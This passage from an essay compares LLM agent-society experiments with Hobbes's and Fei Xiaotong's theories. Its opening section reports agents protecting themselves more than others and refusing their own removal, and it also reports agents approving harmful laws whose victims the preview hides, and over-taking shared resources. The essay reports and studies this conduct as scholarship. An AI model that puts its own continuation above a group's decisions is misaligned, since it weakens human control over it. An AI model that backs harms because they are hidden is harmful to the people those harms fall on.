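Rehm then replayed one removal law from an earlier run on a fixed ballot, changing only when the removal would happen. When it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, 8.3% of voters approved. When it would remove somebody only in a later crisis, so that the preview showed no removal, 54.7% approved. Most voters noticed the clause in the delayed law. Two-thirds of those who saw its summary and 80% of those who saw its full code mentioned the removal in their reasons. Showing the code lowered approval of both versions, but the delayed version still had higher approval.

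Agents also protected themselves more than others, but only when they knew who was at risk. Adding a line that named the future victim of a delayed removal cut approval by 38.6 points when the victim was the voter, and by 5.5 points when it was somebody else. In another set of ballots, for the scarcest lake, 34% of voters accepted their own removal when the prompt added nothing. A sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a sentence telling them to pursue their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. The models therefore showed neither a fixed willingness to sacrifice themselves nor a fixed refusal.

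Three variations on the third lake tested what the groups had lacked. Letting the agents reason at length before proposing and voting raised the share of runs with survival and no starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every success involved removing members. Starting the group with 100 units in its treasury also raised the share to 27.5%, but most of these groups succeeded through a law that shared out the fish, and ten of the eleven kept all five members. In the last variation, one agent could enact laws without a vote. Every removal law it considered passed, yet only 15% of groups survived, an increase that could be due to chance. The dictators enacted fewer laws than the voting groups, 3.3 a run against 3.7, so the result is little evidence of whether a more active ruler would have saved the group.

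### Contracts and mediators

A contract can bind people without giving anyone authority over them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (*CoopEval*, 2026) compared contracts with other arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a common-fund game. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

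A contract can remove Ann and Ben's incentive to attack in their original choice. Each gets 3 if both refrain and 1 if both attack, and a lone attacker gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which a lone attacker pays the victim 2. If Ben refrains, Ann now gets 2 instead of 4 for attacking, and 3 for refraining. If Ben attacks, she gets 1 for attacking and 2 for refraining, so she does better to refrain in both cases. The contract has the same effect as a ruler who fines attackers, except that the fine goes to the victim and both farmers agreed to it.

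A mediator is a third party to whom players can hand over their decisions, under a published rule. In Ann and Ben's case, the mediator could refrain for both if both hand over their decisions. If only one does, it could attack on that player's behalf. Ann then loses nothing by handing over her decision, whatever Ben does, and gains if he hands over his too.

The remaining arrangements, repetition and reputation, add no third party. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and remember the last three rounds. Under reputation, players meet new partners each time and see those partners' recent record. For contracts and mediators, the agents each propose a design, vote, and play under the winner. The table puts average earnings on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates fully. The last column comes from a simulated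 population in which better-scoring models gradually replace worse ones. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this figure for reputation.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after better models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
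| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, and less often in the common-fund game. Hobbes's argument would predict this pattern for selfish players with nothing to enforce an agreement.

The four arrangements are equally good in theory, since Tewolde and colleagues prove that each can make cooperation stable among rational players. Universal defection stays stable too. The large differences in practice therefore reflect what the models can work out and how readily they trust that others have worked it out too. Reputation did worst, and giving agents more information about a partner's past lowered its score further. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that longer histories often make agents less cooperative.

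Contracts raised the group's earnings most, but some models earned much more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, which is possible because players can pay each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. GPT-4o scored lowest, at 0.45. Contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, and this concern applies more strongly to GPT-3.5, the model in Dai and colleagues' simulation.

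### Paying to punish

A program enforces those contracts, so no agent has to pay for enforcement. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tests whether agents will pay for it themselves. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and joins one of two groups, each with its own fund. The program multiplies contributions to a fund by 1.6 and divides the total equally among the group's members, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each gains more by keeping its tokens. Only one group allows members to reward or punish one another afterwards. Each token a member spends adds one to another member's total or takes three away.

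Someone has to pay to punish free riders, but each agent does better if another agent pays. When a member spends one token to punish a free rider, the free rider loses three, and if the free rider then starts contributing, the whole group benefits. Hobbes's subjects avoid this problem by giving all their strength to a sovereign who punishes on their behalf.

Among models that answer without long reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o chose the group with sanctions more than 97% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 59% of the time. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini chose it 28% of the time and o1-preview 48%, while o3-mini chose it 43% of the time when it reasoned briefly, 100% at a medium setting and 70% when it reasoned longest. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's longest setting come from single runs.

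Joining the group with sanctions did not guarantee generosity either. At the medium setting, o3-mini agents joined every time but gave only about 11 of their 20 tokens, as if following a fixed rule. Llama-3.3-70B agents gave nearly all of theirs, slightly more than the human volunteers in the 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues on which the game is based. The human members punished about five times for every three times they rewarded, while every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Rewards did not reduce the group's total, since the recipient gained every token the giver spent. They may be enough among agents already inclined to contribute, but these results provide little evidence of how a group of models would restrain a determined free rider.

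The difference between reasoning models and others also depends on the prompt. *Corrupted by Reasoning* gave agents no goal, and all four models without long reasoning contributed most of their tokens. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its points, and their newer models without reasoning defected as readily as the rest. A model may cooperate because it has learned to be helpful and nobody has told it to compete, and it may stop cooperating if the instructions change.

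### Consent, enforcement and removal

These experiments differ from Dai and colleagues' simulation, and from one another, in who agrees to the authority, who makes agents comply, and whether agents can withdraw their consent.

| Source of authority | Who consents | Who enforces | Can agents end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession (Dai and colleagues) | The robbed agent | The program | No, the bond is permanent |
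| Election (Faulkner and colleagues) | The voters, by plurality | Nobody | Yes, at the next election |
| King (Borah) | Nobody | Nobody, but the king can take what is left | No |
| Law by vote (Rehm) | A majority | The program | They can vote on new laws each round |
| Contract (Tewolde and colleagues) | The players who accept it | The program | It covers one game only |
| Group with sanctions (*Corrupted by Reasoning*) | Each agent that joins | Members, at their own expense | Yes, by leaving next round |

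The experimenters decided all three of these in advance, as well as which kinds of authority could exist. Faulkner and colleagues wrote the candidates' characters and the election rules, and left the plans, votes and catches to the agents. Borah fixed who would be king and let the agents decide only how much to take and, in one condition, what to announce. Rehm left the most open by letting agents write the laws, but the program still imposed majority voting and ensured perfect obedience to whatever passed. Tewolde and colleagues let agents design contracts and then guaranteed payment.

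Obedience is therefore the least tested part of these systems. When a program enforces every law or bond, the agents don't have to solve the problem that Hobbes thought only a sovereign could solve. No agent in the lake or the pool can break a law and face the consequences. In the group with sanctions, where agents have to give something up to enforce the rules, most models avoided punishing.

These studies also include no ruler with both the group's consent and absolute power. Faulkner and colleagues' voters chose a leader who could not seize their fish, so a bad choice did them relatively little harm. Borah's kings could take everything, but no one had voted for them. In Hobbes's commonwealth by institution, people agree to a ruler who can then do as he sees fit. Rehm's dictator comes nearer to such power, since it could pass any valid law, including one removing a rival, but the group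 did not choose it. Nobody asked the agents whether they would elect a king, or tested how one would behave once elected.

Being able to end the arrangement matters most when the ruler is bad. An appointed prosocial leader did better than elected ones, so being able to replace it would have helped the group little, but an appointed competitive leader ruined the lake before anyone could have voted the leader out. Borah's peasants could not vote, speak to one another or resist the king. They could only take more before the king's turn, and some did. GPT-5 agents took more than their sustainable share in 8% of decisions as equals and in 64% as peasants, which helped cause the collapse that a restrained king might have prevented.

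## Comparing the simulated path with Hobbes's account

Dai and colleagues' ruler has more power than the elected leaders and imposed kings of the later experiments, because its subordinates can never refuse it anything. In this respect it resembles Hobbes's sovereign. Dai and colleagues conclude that their agents' path from robbery to a single ruler aligns with Hobbes's theory. The broad sequence matches, since the agents begin in conflict, submit to one of their number and then fight much less, but the details often differ.

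| | Hobbes | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Nearly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a plot or with allies | Nearly equal, because luck decides most fights |
| Causes of quarrel | Competition, distrust and glory | The same three, written into the prompt, and hunger |
| Motive for submitting | Fear of death and hope of a comfortable life | Repeated losses to the same robber |
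| Agreement | Subjects covenant with one another, or the defeated submit to a conqueror | Each loser submits to its robber |
| Authorisation | Subjects accept the sovereign's acts as their own | Subordinates only obey |
| Protection | The duty to obey ends when protection fails | The bond is permanent, with or without protection |
| Right to resist | Subjects can always defend their lives | None |
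| The sovereign's work | Makes laws, judges disputes and commands the army | Chooses from the same actions as everyone else |

### Equality, glory and the fear of death

Hobbes thought people were equal enough that nobody could feel safe, and the simulated agents are nearly that equal. The program draws each agent's strength from a bell curve with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If a victim resists, the robber wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the robber's strength minus the victim's. The strongest and weakest of nine agents typically differ by about 0.6, so the strongest would win only about 64% of fights against the weakest, and most other pairs are more evenly matched.

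In the simulation, agents cannot kill each other or help each other fight, the two abilities that make the weak man dangerous in Hobbes's account. A ruler gains no strength from its subordinates, so even with eight of them it is as likely to lose a fight as it was on the first day. Hobbes's sovereign keeps the peace because he can turn everyone's strength against anyone who breaks it. The simulated ruler has no such common power, and its subordinates obey because the program forces them to.

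The prompt gives agents all three of Hobbes's causes of quarrel from the start. They want more food and land than they need, they feel suspicious because they know little about one another, and they seek a higher rank, which depends on their land, their food and the fights they have won. The experiment therefore can't show that Hobbes picked the right causes.

The agents' motive for submitting is further from Hobbes's account. Hobbes counted on the fear of death to overcome pride. The prompt gives agents a strong desire to avoid violent death, but it ranks glory above self-preservation and includes the phrase "would rather lose your life than suffer slander". A robbed agent has to weigh its desire for glory and its chance of winning, and fear of death plays no part in that calculation. It submits after so many defeats that it no longer expects any glory from fighting. The agents with a one-day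 memory, which gave in only when they had run out of food and land, seem closer to Hobbes's frightened people than the agents in the standard runs.

### A commonwealth by acquisition

If eight people chose a ninth to rule them as chapter 17 of *Leviathan* describes, each of the eight would make a covenant with the other seven. That makes 28 covenants, all between subjects. In the simulation, nine agents unite through eight concessions, each binding a loser to the agent that robbed it, and subordinates make no agreements with each other. An agent also concedes without knowing whether the others will, whereas in chapter 17 people give up their rights only on condition that everyone else does too.

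The agents form a commonwealth by acquisition, the kind that begins with conquest. Hobbes says in chapter 20 that people may submit to a conqueror one by one or together, and these agents submit one by one. If a superior concedes to another agent, its subordinates pass to the new superior, just as the subjects of Hobbes's defeated king owe obedience to the victor. Before a single ruler emerges, several groups exist side by side, each under its own head. This also fits Hobbes's account, because the heads, like his kings, have no common power above them.

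The simulated path only loosely matches even Hobbes's account of conquest. Hobbes's conqueror spares the loser's life, whereas a simulated robber threatens only to take food or land and never asks for obedience. The robber is trying to steal something, but if the victim responds "concede", the victim becomes its permanent subordinate.

Dai and colleagues describe the result in the language of chapter 17, as individuals who "collectively delegate most of their authority to a central entity". But they also write that the simulation mirrors Hobbes's picture of order arising from many separate acts of self-preservation rather than from shared, public deliberation. That description fits conquest but not chapter 17, where people tell one another what they are giving up and on what terms.

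Dai and colleagues could reply that this distinction doesn't matter to Hobbes, who gave the sovereign the same rights in both cases. This is a good reply, so beginning with robbery doesn't by itself make the simulated outcome un-Hobbesian.

It doesn't support the claim that the agents made a social contract, though. Jean Hampton asked how people who cannot keep agreements could agree on a ruler. The agents never face this problem, because a person who surrenders to a conqueror doesn't have to trust his neighbours. Conquest raises the question of why a loser should keep obeying once he is free to run away or fight again. The agents don't face this problem either, because the program makes every concession permanent.

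Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model fear of death, long-term deliberation, or moral reasoning about obligation and justice as full psychological mechanisms. They represented the agents' drives more abstractly, through traits such as aggressiveness, covetousness and the desire for glory. They therefore claim only a "structurally Hobbesian dynamic", not a reconstruction of Hobbes's psychology. The omissions they list are all psychological, but the simulation also lacks the mutual covenant, authorisation and the right to resist, which are structural parts of Hobbes's account.

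### What the ruler gives in return

For Hobbes, people obey a sovereign in exchange for protection. Similarly, a simulated agent has good reason to concede to a robber only if that robber will then keep other robbers away. Even the weakest agent has about a one-in-three chance of winning a fight and keeping its goods, while an agent that concedes loses its goods now and whenever the robber wants them in future.

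The superior has few means of protecting its subordinates. Under its prompt, it should protect them and may punish anyone who robs them, but it has no separate action for punishing, and the closest it can come is to rob the offender. Under one line of the general prompt, agents can rob those who are not subordinates. If agents follow that line, subordinates are safe from outsiders even if their superior does nothing. If they don't, a subordinate whose superior neglects it cannot look for another protector, though Hobbes's subjects could.

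The simulated ruler is also more absolute than Hobbes's. A subordinate has "no right to resist or refuse" when its superior takes any amount of its food and land, even the food it needs to stay alive. Hobbes let subjects refuse an order to go without food. Bishop Bramhall feared that this right to refuse would lead to rebellion, but the simulation cannot test this because its agents cannot rebel.

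The simulation also has no equivalent of authorisation. The prompt for a subordinate requires it to accept what its superior does, but does not require it to treat those acts as its own. Hobbes's subjects also lose the right to accuse the sovereign of injustice, whereas the agents never had a way to do so.

Across 85 runs, robberies fell from 39.1% of actions before a single agent ruled to 3.7% afterwards, and farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7%. Hobbes would have expected both changes, but he would have attributed them to the sovereign's laws and punishments. The simulated ruler has only the four actions it had before it ruled.

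Dai and colleagues don't report the ruler's actions separately, but their averages limit how much it could have stolen. Subordinates cannot resist their ruler, so the robberies that met resistance, 1% of all actions, must have been between subordinates. That leaves at most 2.7% of all actions as robberies by the ruler. As one of nine agents, the ruler takes about 11% of the actions, so the typical ruler robbed on at most about a quarter of its days. It may have acted no differently from its subordinates.

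### What a match would prove

Even if the agents had followed Hobbes in every detail, this would show only that they behaved as one philosopher thought people would, not as people do. Hobbes's theory is not a set of observations, and scholars still dispute it. Dai and colleagues pass quickly over this when they argue that the similarity shows the potential of language models for simulating societies because social contract theory is based on human behaviour. None of Smith and colleagues' groups of students produced a ruler, although the rules made one unlikely. If people in a comparable world didn't follow Hobbes, agents that did would be a poor model of people.

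Later papers have repeated the result with fewer qualifications. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological measurements of language models, reports that the agents' evolution aligns with Hobbes's theory. It also describes conceding as a daily choice, although agents can concede only if another agent robs them.

### Whether the model already knew the story

GPT-3.5 was probably trained on *Leviathan* and commentaries on it, so it might produce Hobbes's story by matching the scenario to those texts. The prompts make this easier by using his vocabulary, including "glory", "covetousness", "violent death" and "commonwealth".

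Researchers have already had this argument about another experiment. Ashery and colleagues reported in 2025 that groups of language-model agents develop shared conventions by interacting, and Barrie and Törnberg objected that the same result would appear if the models were reproducing experiments they had read about. To tell the two explanations apart, Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve models through five well-known experiments, then changed the payoffs so that the published human result was no longer the profitable one.

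Bin Tareaf's clearest test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people still reject some low offers. In his version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so an agent that follows the payoffs should reject an offer of 37 and accept one of 45. He gave every model the same series of offers, from 10 points to 50. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason at length set its acceptance threshold where the payoffs required. Two moved their threshold part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, three never showed a threshold, and one set it where people usually do.

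Bin Tareaf also re-examined the claim about conventions. In his version, 24 agents met in random pairs and each proposed one of ten names, until almost all pairs agreed. The agents seemed to settle on a name without negotiating, but much of their agreement came from copies of one model sharing the same preference when they saw the names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own random order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Dai and colleagues' nine agents are also copies of one model, so shared habits may be part of the reason they all end up conceding.

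A similar test of Hobbes would make submission disadvantageous, perhaps by letting outsiders rob subordinates as often as anyone else, and see whether agents still submitted. Dai and colleagues did not try this, but their sampling results offer indirect evidence against the idea that GPT-3.5 was simply retelling *Leviathan*. When they restricted the model to its likeliest answers, the agents only robbed and resisted, and sometimes never formed a commonwealth. If Hobbes's whole story were the most familiar continuation, this setting should have produced it most reliably.

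The prompt probably has more influence on the end of the story, because it tells a robbed agent when to stop resisting. Hobbes's theory can enter such an experiment through the model's training data or the experimenters' own writing, so removing his vocabulary from the prompts would solve only part of the problem. Borah called a king "Agent D" but left the king's powers unchanged. Replacing "superior" and "commonwealth" with neutral labels here would similarly leave the instructions about when to concede, which would still steer the agents towards submission.

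### Critics and defenders of simulated societies

Bin Tareaf also measured how closely the agents resembled people. Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round of a common-fund game, but none matched human contributions in the last. No model's cooperation rate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fell within the range reported in human studies. Changes that should not matter sometimes had large effects, and swapping the order of the two listed actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Dai and colleagues put robbing first in their list of daily actions and don't report trying any other order. After 9,115 runs, Bin Tareaf concluded that societies of language-model agents can currently support only exploratory claims.

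Most defenders of the method don't propose replacing human evidence with simulations. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) recommends them for stages of research where errors do less harm, such as trying out a new experimental design. Part of its argument is that generating as much data as most experiments collect would have cost tens of dollars in 2024, so researchers can afford to run many flawed simulations and check which results hold up. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly treats simulations as a source of hypotheses and a way to pre-test experiments. It also argues that they can surprise their designers, since even tightly scripted systems regularly behave in ways nobody planned.

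Repeating a simulation reduces random error, but it cannot remove a bias that every run shares, such as one the model learned in training. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists inherited social bias among the limits of language-model agents, along with too little variety between them and the difficulty of seeing why they act as they do. Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, are more hopeful about simulating whole groups, including how norms form, but they also want strong validation first.

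Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, avoid the question of whether agents resemble people by arguing that researchers should study agent societies for their own sake. On this view, whether agents form hierarchies when companies put them to work together would matter much more than whether they behave like Hobbes's people. Lee and colleagues require a society to have members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy and a large population in lasting contact. Dai and colleagues' agents have objectives and rules, but they are not yet a society by this standard because there are only nine of them and each chooses from a short list of actions.

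### Arnold's dangers of modelling

Dai and colleagues anticipated some of these criticisms by answering Eckhart Arnold's *What's Wrong With Social Simulations?* (2014), a paper on older kinds of simulation. As they summarise him, Arnold holds that we can learn about real social processes from a simulation only if it is robust and "empirically identifiable", which roughly means that researchers can find the modelled causes in the real world. He thought Thomas Schelling's model of segregation met both conditions. In that model, people move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and this is enough to separate a mixed town. Arnold rejected Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma because small variations overturn their conclusion.

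Arnold also warned of four dangers, which Dai and colleagues list differently in two places. The first list is neglecting causes that are hard to formalise, making arbitrary choices for lack of evidence, gaining false understanding from a flawed model, and choosing questions because they suit the method rather than because they matter to society. The later list, which they answer, is oversimplification, overinterpretation, unvalidated assumptions and lack of transparency. It omits choosing questions to suit the method, and the paper doesn't discuss whether researchers have used language models to study a question the models can't answer because the method was available.

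They respond to the concern about oversimplification by saying that the agents have traits, drives and memories, and that the result held when they changed these. But the two character traits they varied, aggressiveness and covetousness, hardly affected behaviour, so including them adds little realism. To guard against overinterpretation, they call the simulation a thought experiment and say it shows only that this pattern can arise from the drives and constraints they wrote. This careful claim is hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they take the match as a sign that language models can reproduce forces that may shape human societies.

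The simulation's designers defend their assumptions by deriving them from established theories. They take scarcity and competition from evolutionary game theory and psychology, and obedience and sovereignty from Hobbes. This would be a strength in most simulations, but here it makes the test easier to pass because some of the rules come from the theory being tested.

Their answer on transparency is the most convincing. They print the prompts and define the traits and measures, which makes a comparison like this one possible. But GPT-3.5 itself can't be inspected, and they offer their data only on request.

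### A Chinese theory in a different world

Like the agents in Dai and colleagues' simulation, those in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) seem to confirm a classic theory, in this case the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong's account of rural society. In *From the Soil*, Fei described that society as a set of circles around each person, like ripples in water. Obligation, trust and cooperation are strongest among close kin and weaken with distance, and authority does not depend on a central power. Ji, Chen and colleagues tested whether this pattern would appear among 18 agents, with two families of six and six agents who belonged to neither.

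The simulation lasts 30 rounds. In each round, the program sorts agents into communities according to how close they feel to one another, on a scale from one to five. The agents make speeches and propose how they and others should divide their work among three resources, then each decides how to divide its own. The community pools what it produces and shares it out by preference. The agents then judge one another's conduct and revise how close they feel. Ji and colleagues tested two versions, one in which all agents had the same skills and one in which each group specialised in a different resource. They ran each version five times with different random seeds, mainly using the model DeepSeek-V3.

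When skills were equal, 34.2% of proposals stayed within a family, 34.3% went from family members to unaligned agents, and 6.9% went from one family to the other. Some agents also had lasting authority over what others did, which Ji and colleagues measure by how closely an agent's proposals match the recipients' final decisions. Family members who felt closer to their community had more authority. Authority was no longer linked to family when the groups had different skills and needed one another's products.

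These results fit Fei's picture, but the case for authority based on kinship is weak. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for how many proposals each agent made, the connection between closeness, family and authority shrank from 0.603 to 0.114, too small to distinguish from zero. Making proposals did predict authority, but partly by definition, because an agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero.

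Much of the pattern was also there at the start. Ji and colleagues fixed who belonged to which family, how close the agents felt at first, and a "kinship protection floor", apparently a minimum level of closeness among relatives. When they removed the parts of the program that made agents interpret one another's behaviour emotionally, judge it morally and keep track of closeness, agents still specialised in particular kinds of work, but proposals between families fell from 6.9% to 0.7% of the total and average authority fell by 70%. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern came from their design and not from the language model's habits. They are probably right, and they based the design on sociological theories about emotion, group identity and moral judgement, much as Dai and colleagues based their prompts on Hobbes.

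Ji and colleagues report similar patterns with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But their comparison of the full and reduced versions gives DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini the same figures to the last decimal place on four measures. Two different models would hardly ever match this closely, so the table may contain a copying error. The researchers also acknowledge that training data may have influenced the results, and a Chinese model's training data very likely includes discussion of Fei.

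### Whether the world decides which theory wins

Each simulation could produce something like the outcome its own theory predicts, but not the outcome the other theory predicts. Ji and colleagues' agents cannot rob or surrender, so no sovereign could arise by conquest. Dai and colleagues' agents have no relatives and cannot hold a discussion, so they could not have formed Fei's circles of kin. Both groups found the outcome they were looking for, and neither result counts against the other theory.

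Hobbes and Fei disagree about something that evidence could settle. Hobbes thought the peoples of America lived in a state of war. Ji and colleagues cite anthropological work on societies in Africa, Melanesia and the Middle East that have no central ruler, where people cooperate according to kinship and close relatives unite against more distant ones. Hobbes could answer that families ready to unite against one another are what he meant by war. Fei's defenders could reply that people in these societies farm, trade and keep their obligations, which Hobbes said they could not do. Evidence about how people in these societies lived bears on this dispute far more directly than either simulation does.

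The design of a simulated world doesn't fully determine what its agents do. Most of Masumori and Ikegami's models never attacked, even when starving, and Dai and colleagues' agents sometimes failed to unite when sampling was strict. A theory can therefore fail in a world designed to suit it, and we learn more from such a failure than from a success, because the design already favoured the theory. A fairer test of Hobbes against Fei would give agents relatives and let them talk, rob, surrender, form alliances or leave a protector who fails them.
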